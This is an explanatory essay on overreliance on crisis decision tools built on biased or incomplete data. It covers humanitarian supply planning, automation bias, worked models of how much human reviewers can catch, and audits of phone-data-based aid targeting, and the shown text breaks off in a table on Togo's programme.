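# Overreliance on Algorithmic Decision Tools Built on Biased or Incomplete Data in Crises

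## Crisis decision tools and what counts as relying on them too much

Aid agencies, emergency services and armed forces use software to forecast needs, map damage, plan routes, decide who qualifies for help and propose targets. Most of this software is decision-support tools, which give a forecast, score, ranking, summary or recommendation and leave a person to decide. Crises make the data behind these tools less reliable, because roads close, phone masts fail, people move and last year's records no longer describe the place accurately. *Overreliance* means following a tool's output more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. The worry is that staff under pressure will do this when the data are least reliable.

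### One relief delivery, from report to truck

Suppose a river floods a district and the local office of the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food-aid agency, must decide how much grain to send. WFP runs real tools for most stages of such a decision.

The process begins with a field report, in which staff or a partner organisation count the families who have lost their food stores. If nobody has reached the villages beyond a broken bridge, the report has no number for them. Missing information is easiest to fix at this stage, because the person filing the report can write "not visited" instead of leaving a blank.

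The number then enters a dataset, alongside stock levels, prices and population figures. A WFP project overview updated in March 2026 describes planning data scattered across sources and systems. *UN World Food Programme*, a 2022 article on the agency's analytics, described a platform called DOTS that automates and synchronises such data flows. Merging data can also lose information, since a blank may turn into a zero, or two spellings of one village may become two villages. A data manager can catch either mistake by checking the raw reports, but automation is largely meant to spare people that work.

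Next comes a model. The 2022 article also described Optimus, which chooses the contents of food rations and the supply plan together by mixed-integer programming, a method that searches for the best plan under a set of constraints when some choices come only in whole units. SCOUT, another planning tool, takes account of prices, transport costs, lead times and access constraints, according to WFP. A textbook version of such a problem looks like this:

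minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every district j

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of tonnes sent from warehouse i to district j, cᵢⱼ is the cost per tonne, and dⱼ is the district's estimated need. The calculation takes dⱼ as given. If the true need is 700 tonnes but the estimate is 400, the calculation finds the cheapest way to deliver 400 tonnes, and the plan does not show the 300-tonne shortfall.

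A dashboard then shows the plan to a supply planner. WFP's Prisma, which the agency calls a control tower, does this kind of work in 44 country offices. A single figure can easily appear on a screen without any sign of how old the count is or which villages it left out.

The planner can approve the plan, delay it, change the tonnage, or phone the district first. *Human oversight* is an arrangement that lets a person check, change or stop what a tool recommends, and an *override* is a decision to depart from the recommendation. How much the planner can add depends on *independent information*, which is knowledge that did not come from the tool or its data. A call from a driver who has seen the far bank of the river would qualify, but a second dashboard that draws on the same field report would not.

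The last step is delivery. Route the Meals, a tool WFP had piloted in nine countries by July 2024, works out delivery routes and warehouse sites. At the distribution point, staff find more people in the queue than on the list. This is *ground truth*, meaning facts established by direct observation. Staff can cut rations or request more food, but grain already sent elsewhere will not come back that week.

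Agencies have good reasons to work this way. WFP says Prisma cut the time its Afghanistan office needs to produce its regular supply plan from 15 days to two. It also credits SCOUT with shortening emergency supply planning from two weeks to one day, and with helping to avoid a month-long break in nutrition aid for 270,000 people in 2023. These figures, all from WFP itself, cover time, money and continuity, but don't compare estimated need with actual need. The real chain is also less connected than the invented one. An evaluation that WFP (2026) presented to its Executive Board in February found that the agency's digital tools were still fragmented and could not support decisions from end to end.

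### The main kinds of tool

- Demand forecasts and routing tools estimate who will need what and where, then plan purchases, storage and transport, as in the flood example.
- Damage maps compare satellite images from before and after a disaster and mark buildings that look changed. Shadows, debris and shifts in vegetation can pass for structural damage, reports Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*.
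- Aid-eligibility scores rank households by estimated poverty or vulnerability. They may rest on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as phone use for poverty.
- Language-model summaries condense situation reports, emails and social media posts for coordinators who cannot read them all. Related text-sorting tools pull out location, urgency and type of need, and Utkar notes that mixed languages, informal phrasing and misinformation make them less accurate.
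- Emergency-call triage software suggests how urgent a call is, and what to send, while the call-taker is still on the line.
- Military target-recommendation systems combine intelligence from several sources and propose people, vehicles or buildings for an officer to approve or reject.

### What a crisis does to data and decisions

Relief planners and online shops both forecast demand and plan routes, but a relief planner may have only hours to decide, and the disaster may have broken the gauges, phone networks and offices that supply the data. An online shop has years of sales records, its next week will probably resemble this one, and a parcel sent to the wrong house can be returned.

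Conditions may also be unlike anything on record. This is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. Utkar describes a flood-warning tool for Bangladesh that learned from past rainfall and floodplain maps and flagged districts where conditions began to resemble earlier floods. Rainfall stations covered the country unevenly, some records had gaps, and the model's confidence fell when extreme weather departed from historical patterns. Falling confidence can alert staff to the problem, but a model can also keep producing high-confidence figures for a situation that its training data never covered.

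Mistakes in these settings are often irreversible, as with a missed evacuation or a missile strike. The people affected can rarely appeal, because they may not know that a score existed and may find no office open to hear them. Without appeals, there is no longer a source of correction that ordinary services depend on. A bank, for example, hears from at least some of the customers it wrongly turned down.

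Data can be biased, incomplete or outdated. *Biased* data err in a consistent direction for some people or places. Utkar reports that developers often train damage-mapping models on images from a narrow set of regions, which makes the models less reliable on other building types. *Incomplete* data leave people or places out. In the crisis-forecasting tools he describes, reports of displacement from remote or conflict-affected areas arrived late or in part, and the risk indicators for those areas were sometimes lower than conditions on the ground suggested. In several instances, the areas with the weakest data were also the most vulnerable. *Outdated* data were once correct but no longer are, as when a register still lists a building under its former use. That is the sort of fault at issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

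Utkar writes for Omdena, an organisation whose deployments appear in his article. The article is good evidence that these faults occur in working systems, but it gives no error rates, so we can't tell from it how often they occur.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See that researchers still use, separates two ideas that everyday speech often blurs: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the intention to use the system, but people can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic system may have no time to switch it on. An official may also follow a damage map despite doubting it, because there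 is no other map.

Lee and See recalled an example of each kind of mismatch. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

So a survey in which crisis staff say they trust a forecast does not show that they overrely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat overreliance as something people do, and point out that people can rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, whether or not they trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed recent experiments and concluded that researchers cannot tell from trust measurements whether people rely on AI appropriately.

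*Automation bias* is a narrower idea, the tendency to accept automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. People make a *commission error* when they act on a wrong recommendation, and an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to research on aviation and monitoring tasks. Omission errors may be harder to notice in a crisis, because a district that sends no reports triggers no alert, and people can mistake the lack of alerts for good news.

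### Four outcomes of advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names the four possible outcomes when a person follows or rejects advice that is right or wrong. In that experiment, the AI's advice was correct on 75 per cent of trials. The percentages below are shares of all trials, and the two figures for advice that participants followed are calculated by subtraction.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
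|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct adherence (54.2%) | Detrimental override (20.8%) |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence (15.3%) | Corrective override (9.7%) |

Overreliance leads to detrimental adherence. *Algorithm aversion*, the rejection of a tool's output even though it is better than the alternative, leads to detrimental override. If a dashboard that shows no alerts is treated as advice to do nothing, omission errors also count as detrimental adherence.

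The participants rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and about 28 per cent of the right advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. Researchers commonly add correct adherence and corrective override and call the sum "appropriate reliance", which was 63.9 per cent here. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent. When participants were given both explanations and a breakdown of the advice by type of input, the score rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent because they followed the AI more often, though they got no better at spotting its errors.

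*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure of overreliance. It records a person's decision before and after the advice, and counts only cases where the person was right at first, received wrong advice and switched. This isolates the harm the advice did, but it requires a record of the first decision, which an ordinary log of approvals does not contain.

Rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of India's community health workers, argues that a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This argument holds where the fallback is decent. A town that ignores a correct flood warning has no comparable fallback, so crisis planners cannot assume that rejecting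 advice is the cautious choice.

### Why a bad outcome does not prove overreliance

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) judges reliance on a tool by the person's strategy rather than the outcome. Reliance is appropriate when the person could expect the tool to do better than they would alone. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the software gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the bank officer was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Judged by strategy, a planner who follows a forecast may have done nothing wrong even if a district goes hungry, in which case the fault lies with whoever supplied the data or put the tool into use. An officer who signs off a tool's list without reading it, however, has overrelied if the tool has a poor record in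 such conditions, even when the list happens to be right.

A tool's good record in ordinary years gives little basis for expectations about how it will perform in a flood unlike any before it. A finding of overreliance therefore needs evidence that the tool's output was wrong or unreliable in those conditions, and that the reviewer had a reason to doubt it or could have found one in time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the idea into arithmetic. They define a person's reliance level as

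γ = Pr(the person follows the tool | the tool and the person's own judgement differ)

and compare it with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would choose. A higher level than that is overreliance and a lower one is underreliance. They then separate the loss from following too often or too seldom from what they call discrimination loss, which comes from following on the wrong occasions.

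Suppose a planner and a forecast disagree about 100 districts. The forecast is right in 70 and the planner in 30, and the information available to the planner would let an ideal reviewer tell which is right in each district. The ideal reviewer follows the forecast 70 times and gets all 100 right. A planner who always follows it gets 70 right, and her whole loss comes from overreliance. Another planner follows it 70 times but picks those districts at random. She gets 58 right (49 where she follows the forecast and 9 where she does not). She follows the forecast as often as the ideal reviewer, so her whole loss is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish the districts where the forecast is right from those where it is wrong. She also does worse than the planner who always follows the forecast. Telling staff to override the forecast more often will not help unless they also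 have some way to tell when it is wrong.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out what must follow if data have certain gaps, but theory does not establish that the gaps exist. An audit compares data or model output with ground truth, so it can show that a tool was wrong, but not whether anyone acted on the error. Interviews and surveys record what staff believe and what they say they do, so they give more direct evidence of trust and of organisations' motives than of reliance.

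In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can fill in all four cells of the table, but the conditions are further from real work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used simulated AI, and the tasks came mostly from education, business and leisure. Tests of safeguards, which compare decisions with and without some change to the review, have the same weakness when they recruit similar participants. Field studies observe staff using tools at work, but researchers often cannot learn what would have happened if the staff had decided differently.

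Case reports establish that a particular chain of events took place, but not how often such events happen. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They counted a case only when all three models agreed, and one of the researchers then checked the labels. Reported incidents of overreliance rose as AI spread. But the label covered any reliance without adequate checking, which is broader than relying on a tool more than its accuracy warrants, and the count leaves out unreported incidents. Figures from one setting also transfer poorly to another, because Bengio and colleagues find that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

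## Theory: how gaps in data pass through a tool and its reviewer

A hypothetical flood shows how a data fault in the field can affect the final decision. Two districts need food, with 1,000 households in need in District A and 2,000 in District B. In A the phone network still works, and 60 per cent of those households report their need. In B most phone masts are down, and only 15 per cent do. The relief office receives 600 reports from A and 300 from B, so a tool that allocates 90 trucks in proportion to reports sends 60 to A and 30 to B. Allocating them in proportion to need would send 30 to A and 60 to B.

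### People missing from the count

The tool has made no arithmetical mistake. If district i has nᵢ households in need and a share rᵢ of them report, a proportional rule gives

trucksᵢ = total trucks × nᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼrⱼ

Dividing by nᵢ leaves rᵢ as the only term that differs between districts. Households in A are four times as likely to report as households in B, so each household in need in A gets four times as much food as one in B, however large the need in B is.

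Low reporting distorts the split only when the reporting rate differs between districts. If only 10 per cent of households reported in both districts, the office would hold 100 reports from one and 200 from the other, and would still divide the trucks correctly. The harm is worst when the same event puts people in need and stops them reporting, as when a flood destroys both the houses and the phone mast.

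More reports through the same channel would not reveal the problem. The figures 600 and 300 fit the real situation, but they would also fit one in which every household in need has reported and A has twice the need of B. Telling the two situations apart requires information from outside the reports. If surveyors visited 200 randomly chosen households in need in each district, they would find that about 120 had reported in A and about 30 in B. Dividing 600 by 0.6 and 300 by 0.15 then gives the true figures, 1,000 and 2,000. Audits are needed to measure how large such gaps are in real crises.

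The fault can also go undetected when the tool is tested. If the office checks the tool's forecast of 600 and 300 reports against the following week's reports, and 600 and 300 arrive, the forecast looks perfect. Haas, a data-protection researcher at Maastricht University, warned in a 2025 post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that test data that lean towards the more visible populations can hide a model's gaps and give its users false confidence.

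### Proxies, old records, merged areas and shift

A proxy can mislead even when the data cover everyone. An agency without poverty figures may estimate poverty from phone use, based on how the two were related in a few places where it measured both. The estimate depends on that relationship still holding. After a flood, a power cut may reduce phone use in a rich suburb and make it look poor, while a busy phone shared by three poor families may look like it belongs to one comfortable household. Counting calls more precisely would not correct either error.

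Models sometimes learn proxies that nobody chose. Haas gives the example of satellite images, phone records and location-tagged posts that cluster where journalists and donors have been active. A model that learns from them may associate urgency with past visibility rather than need. A military system may treat carrying a weapon as a sign that someone is a fighter, although police officers carry weapons too. According to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which covers computer support for military decisions, such assumptions may put some civilians at greater risk, including people who carry weapons legitimately.

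Records go out of date at different speeds. If 2 per cent of households move each month, about 78 per cent of the addresses in a register are still correct after a year, and a planner can allow for this slow decay. But if a flood displaces half a district overnight, the register still lists the old addresses. Funding also affects the data. Haas warned that uncertainty over the future of FEWS NET, an early-warning system for hunger, could leave crises undetected and degrade the data available to train later models.

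Merging areas in a dataset hides differences in need between them. Suppose District B consists of a valley and a hill town with 2,000 households each, and 1,600 households in the valley and 400 in the town need food. A dataset that merges the two correctly shows 4,000 households, half of them in need. If B did get its 60 trucks and the office divided them by population, the valley and the town would receive 30 each. Dividing them by need would send 48 to the valley and 12 to the town. A reviewer who sees only district totals would have no reason to object to the equal split.

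Distribution shift comes in two forms. In the first, the inputs move outside the range of past records, as when more rain falls in a day than any gauge has measured before. Software can check for this by comparing today's inputs with the old ones. In the second, which is much harder to spot, the inputs look ordinary but their meaning has changed. For example, a new embankment upstream may cause 100 millimetres of rain to flood a village that used to stay dry. The rainfall figures would not show this, so the office would learn of it only from ground truth. In war, an opponent may cause the shift on purpose. The ICRC points out that adversaries behave deceptively, which quickly makes training data obsolete, and that one error can cascade through all the functions that follow.

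### How one delivery changes the next count

Deliveries also affect the data for the next decision. Suppose the trucks that reach A bring staff who register households, and reporting there rises from 60 to 75 per cent while reporting in B stays at 15 per cent. The office now has 750 reports from A and 300 from B, and A's share rises from 60 trucks to about 64. If some households in B conclude that reporting is pointless and the rate there falls to 10 per cent, A gets about 71. At 90 per cent in A and 5 per cent in B, A gets 81 trucks and B gets nine, although need has not changed. Haas describes the same spiral in general terms, in which people who distrust a system engage with it less, the agency can ethically collect less data, and the system performs worse.

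The example assumes that deliveries do not reduce the number of reports. If households in A stopped reporting once they had eaten, A's count would fall and the loop would weaken. This kind of feedback therefore depends on what people must do to stay on the list, which an agency can find out.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day a police officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits is a random draw whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, so further visits do not bring the split into line with the equal crime rates. When the rates are 10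 and 11 per cent, the second area ends up with all the visits, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

Those results assume that the police record only the crimes they discover on their visits. Crimes that residents report by phone weaken the loop, because those reports come in wherever the officer is. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the 10 per cent area would settle at about 46 per cent of visits, close to its fair share of 48 per cent, if residents' reports carried half the weight in the data. It would settle at about 29 per cent if those reports carried 5 per cent of the weight. This calculation assumes that residents in both areas report crime in proportion to its true rate.

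The truck example differs from policing in that each round starts from fresh reports and reporting cannot pass 100 per cent, so A's share stays below 100 per cent as long as anybody in B still reports. But registrations prompted by a truck's arrival resemble the crimes an officer discovers on a visit, and the urn model gives a reason to record them separately from unprompted reports.

### What a reviewer can catch

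All these faults reach the planner as a number or a recommended plan. The ICRC's publication describes systems that merge several analyses into one output, so that steps which people used to take separately become a single choice to approve or reject. A simple model shows how much that last check can do. The chance that a reviewer catches a wrong recommendation is

P(catch) = P(examines the case) × P(has independent information about it) × P(overrides)

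To catch an error, a reviewer must open the file, know something relevant that the tool's data don't show, and refuse to sign because of it. The chance of each step applies only to the cases that passed the step before.

Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations a day and 5 per cent of them, or 10, are wrong. If the three chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, their product is 0.14, so the reviewer catches 1.4 errors a day on average.

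| Change to the review | Errors caught out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None (0.5, 0.4, 0.7) | 1.4 |
| Examines every case (0.5 doubled to 1) | 2.8 |
| Has independent information twice as often (0.4 doubled to 0.8) | 2.8 |
| Always overrides when she knows better (0.7 raised to 1, since it cannot double) | 2.0 |
| Examines every case and always overrides, with the same information | 4.0 |

As the last row shows, even a perfectly diligent and fearless reviewer will miss six out of ten errors if they have independent information on only 40 per cent of them.

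An office also cannot raise one factor without affecting the others. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each. If she examines only half of them, she has 288 seconds per case, perhaps long enough to phone somebody in the district. If the office requires her to examine every case, she loses that extra time. If her chance of finding independent information then drops from 0.4 to 0.2, she catches 1.4 errors, the same number as when she examined half the cases.

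The figure of 0.4 must also hold for the wrong recommendations, but the reviewer often knows least about those, because whatever caused the gap in the tool's data can also keep her from getting the missing information. The broken masts that kept District B's households out of the data also prevent the planner from phoning them. If she has independent information on 40 per cent of all cases but on only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, she catches 0.35 errors a day, or about one every three days.

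The formula leaves out the errors that overrides can introduce. On the same day, the tool makes 190 correct recommendations. If the reviewer wrongly overrides just 1 per cent of them, she adds 1.9 errors while removing 1.4. Whether her overrides do more harm than good depends on how serious each error is.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. These conditions are close to the three factors. They also distinguish the person who corrects single outputs from those who watch a system's results over time and can have it retrained or redesigned. This distinction matters for missing data because no single file from District B looks wrong, but a month with almost no files from the whole district might.

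*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need. Time mainly affects the first factor in the formula, while evidence and expertise mainly affect the second. Authority and protection determine whether a planner who knows the tool is wrong dares to say so.

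*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows how such factors interact in a simulation of food-benefit payments in the United States, though there the software flags possible errors and people correct them. When the researchers lowered the chance that the software flags a detectable error from 80 to 60 per cent, review based on its flags alone reached the study's target in 17 jurisdictions. When they instead lowered the chance that a person corrects a flagged error by the same amount, the number was again 17, as one would expect if the two chances multiply. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the numbers to 25 and 24 respectively, since people could then find errors that the software had missed. Even perfect flagging did not expose the types of error that the software could not detect.

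Some models of oversight leave out the later factors. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a confidence score to choose which decisions a person should audit. The method is meant to keep the overall error rate below a target with as few audits as possible. Its guarantees hold for any pattern of scores and errors, but they assume that an auditor always corrects an error in an audited case. Under that assumption, the reviewer in the example above would catch five errors instead of 1.4.

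### Combining two estimates

A planner may have an estimate of her own to set beside the tool's. Suppose both estimate the number of households in need, both are unbiased (correct on average), and their errors are independent. The best weighted average then follows a simple rule, in which V stands for variance, the average squared error:

weight on the planner's estimate = V(tool) / (V(tool) + V(planner))

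The planner's estimate gets the weight w that minimizes w²V(planner) + (1 − w)²V(tool), and the tool's estimate gets the rest. If the tool is typically off by 100 households and the planner by 200, the variances are 10,000 and 40,000, and the planner's estimate gets a weight of 0.2. The combined estimate is typically off by about 89 households, so a planner who is only half as accurate as the tool can still improve on its estimate. Experiments can test whether people give advice close to its proper weight.

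The improvement depends on the errors being independent. If the planner has read some of the same field reports as the tool, the two will tend to be wrong together. With C for the covariance, which measures how far the errors move together, the weight on the planner's estimate becomes

(V(tool) − C) / (V(tool) + V(planner) − 2C)

At a correlation of 0.5, C is 10,000 in this example and the weight on the planner's estimate falls to zero. An office that kept giving her estimate a weight of 0.2 would typically be off by 106 households, which is worse than using the tool alone.

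Bias shared by the tool and the planner does even more damage. Suppose 2,000 households in District B are in need, but the tool estimates 300 and the planner, who has read the same 300 reports, estimates 320. Any weighted average of the two will fall between 300 and 320, far below the true figure. The estimates are close because they share a source, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

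The same goes for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the tool and the planner each judge correctly nine times out of ten whether a village needs help. If their errors are independent, they are right about 99 per cent of the time when they agree (0.81 / 0.82). If the planner takes her answer from the tool's data, they always agree and are right 90 per cent of the time. An office that records only that they agreed cannot tell which of these accuracy rates applies.

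*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a related result about AI reviewers that screen research papers. In its hypothetical example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions, and human experts accept 120 of them. Unless the AI reviewers err independently, the pattern of nominations alone would be consistent with any acceptance rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The experts' verdicts show how many nominations were good but not how many good papers the AI reviewers missed, so based on those verdicts alone, the AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13 to 100 per cent of the acceptable papers.

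An aid agency that visits only the households on its list is in the same position. It can find people who should not be on the list, but it learns nothing about those who are missing. In the paper's example, experts who read 192 of the 800 rejected submissions could estimate the share of good papers among all 800 to within five percentage points. The overlap between reviewers' nominations can also be used to estimate how many good papers were missed. Excluding everything the third reviewer nominated, reviewers 1 and 2 had six acceptable papers in common, and each found 30 that the other missed. Multiplying 30 by 30 and dividing by six gives an estimate of 150 missed papers, which is a minimum if the reviewers tend to notice the same ones. Agencies could compare two lists of households in this way, and the result would also be a minimum if both lists favour the same well-connected villages.

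### Why monitoring is a hard job

The chances in the error-catching formula also change as people get used to a tool. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic explanation, drawing on industrial plants and flight decks. One irony is that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, yet leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

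Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only watches lacks this feel and has to act in an emergency on minimal information. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Similarly, a relief planner who once phoned every district to build the plan knows whom to call when a number looks odd, but a successor who has only approved plans may not. The chance that the reviewer has independent information therefore falls over the years, even though the tool hasn't changed.

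Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that operators don't notice it until it is beyond control. Software in a relief office would do the same if it filled in missing reports with last month's figures, because the dashboard would not show that a district had stopped reporting.

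Bainbridge's most serious irony is that designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. She called this an impossible task, which is hard to dispute when the task is checking the computer's calculations. But she allowed that operators can still judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. A planner who knows that a bridge is down can reject a delivery plan without redoing its arithmetic, so the problem is worst for reviewers who have no information of their own.

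*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields in which technology plays a critical role, concluded that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea of ironies to training, procedures and design, where a solution can also increase the problem it was meant to reduce. An agency that responds to overreliance with another course or checklist should at least ask how much of the reviewer's 144 seconds it would take up.

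In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency mainly in terms of attention. They reviewed earlier studies and found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task may lose because checking it so rarely turns up an error. In the review example, a reviewer who catches 1.4 errors in eight hours works for nearly six hours per catch. If the tool improves and only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, she catches one error every three or four days, while colleagues come to her with urgent questions. Shifting her attention to them is reasonable given her experience, but it leaves the office exposed to the tool's errors when a flood makes its past accuracy irrelevant.

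Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have also found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading scans. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts the view that people use a tool's output as a shortcut to save the effort of looking for information with the view that they trust the tool more than it deserves. It therefore distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person does not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which a person knows of the evidence and follows the tool anyway.

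In the formula, weak bias lowers the first two factors and strong bias lowers the third. The remedies also differ, since extra time does little for a planner who has already seen the contrary evidence and discounted it. Earlier experiments described by Jovchevski and colleagues suggest when each account applies. Belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when contrary information was easy to get, but effort and vigilance mattered more when it was hard to get. In crises, information is usually hard to get. Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias, in which case whoever set the workload is responsible.

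### The comparison with unaided judgement

One counterargument, drawn from research on clinical and statistical prediction, is that unaided judgement is also biased. In clinical prediction an expert weighs each case, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the facts. An official may favour the district she visited last, or judge the same file differently when tired, whereas a fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same figures. Evidence that a tool makes errors is therefore not enough to show that people should rely on it less. Its results need to be compared with the decisions people would make without it.

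Whether the same tool, using the same data, helps or harms depends on what the office would have done without it. In the truck example, the tool sends 30 trucks to the wrong district. That is worse than splitting the 90 trucks equally, which would have misplaced only 15. But it is better than answering the loudest callers and sending 75 trucks to A, which would have misplaced 45.

Haas makes this case for humanitarian work, though she is also critical of the data. She argues that people are not inherently better at identifying needs, and that existing methods also suffer from limited data, human error and a shortage of expertise. Her example is Meditron, a medical language model that the ICRC was considering. Even if it were far from perfect, it could improve access to medical knowledge where hardly any exists. Bainbridge's work supports this view, as she found that people can be impressive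 problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it.

I think the argument is right about the standard of comparison, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. An office needs ground truth to score both the tool and the alternative. If it scores them against incoming reports, a tool that forecasts reports will win even when it sends food to the wrong place. The errors may also be distributed differently, because the mistakes of twenty planners with different prejudices will partly cancel out across a country, while a tool with one gap makes the same mistake in every district with broken masts. And if planners lose their skills in the way Bainbridge described, unaided judgement will look worse after five years with the tool than it did before, and the tool will seem more valuable partly because planners have become worse at working without it.

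For some decisions, accuracy is not the only standard. The ICRC holds that the law of armed conflict requires people to make legal determinations, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and to assess information from all available sources. A commander who relied solely on one system's output would probably not meet that obligation, even if the system had a better record than the commander's staff.

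## Audits: how crisis data and models compare with conditions on the ground

Auditing a tool requires ground truth, which crisis offices usually lack. Auditors have taken it from records kept for other purposes, paid for surveys, or waited until the forecast event had happened. The error figures they report depend heavily on which of these methods they used.

### Phone data and the people missing from it

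During the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials used smartphone locations to see where people gathered. Much of this data came from SafeGraph, a company that collected locations from about 47 million devices through apps whose users had agreed to share them. It offered hourly visit counts for more than six million shops, parks, schools and other places. The national public health agency, the California governor's office and several large cities used the data, although SafeGraph did not disclose which apps it came from.

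SafeGraph checked its own data and judged it "well-sampled across demographic categories". But it inferred the age and race of each device's owner from the census area where the device spent its nights, which assumes that owners resemble their neighbours. Some of these areas had four times as many devices as residents.

Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, found a better comparison in an election. North Carolina's records for the 2018 general election list who voted in person on the day, along with each voter's age and race. The researchers matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places and checked how many of them the phone data had picked up. Many polling places are also community centres or churches with visitors of their own, so the researchers subtracted the usual traffic:

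coverage = (devices on election day − average for the days before and after) / voters who came

On election day, polling places with more voters tended to show more devices in the phone data, but the rank correlation was only 0.38. At polling places with 20 extra devices, actual turnout ranged from about 300 to 2,300. Coverage was lower where more of the voters were over 65 or non-white. To check that this did not just reflect the kinds of buildings involved, the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays. For both age and race, the correlation was more negative on election day than on any of those weekdays.

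The audit then calculated who would lose if officials distributed masks in proportion to device counts. The table divides polling places at the median for age and for race.

| Voters at the polling place | Share of masks by phone data | Share by actual turnout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
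| Older, more non-white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

A voter at a polling place in the top row counted for about twice as much as one in the bottom row. These are the unequal reporting rates from the flood example, measured in real data, and they disadvantaged the groups at highest risk from the virus. Checking age and race separately would have understated the disparity, because polling places with younger voters also tended to have more non-white voters, so each gap partly hid the other.

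SafeGraph released only totals, so the audit describes places rather than individuals. It cannot show whether older people are underrepresented because they use smartphones less or because they live in rural areas with poor reception. Either way, a mask programme based on the data would give them less than their share. The figures come from a single state and predate the pandemic by more than a year, and the mask allocation is hypothetical.

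### Phone-based aid in Togo

In 2020, Togo's government wanted to extend Novissi, an emergency cash programme, to poor people in rural areas. It had no register of household incomes, and its last census dated from 2011, so it used phone data to decide who got aid. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped design the two-step method and then measured its errors in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

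Satellite-based wealth estimates first helped identify the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. A model then estimated how poor each phone subscriber was from their past phone use. The researchers had surveyed a sample of subscribers about their living conditions and trained the model to predict the answers from the phone records. The money would cover 29 per cent of people in these areas, so the researchers measured each method's *exclusion error*, the share of the poorest 29 per cent it would miss.

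| Method | Rural programme, 2020 | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
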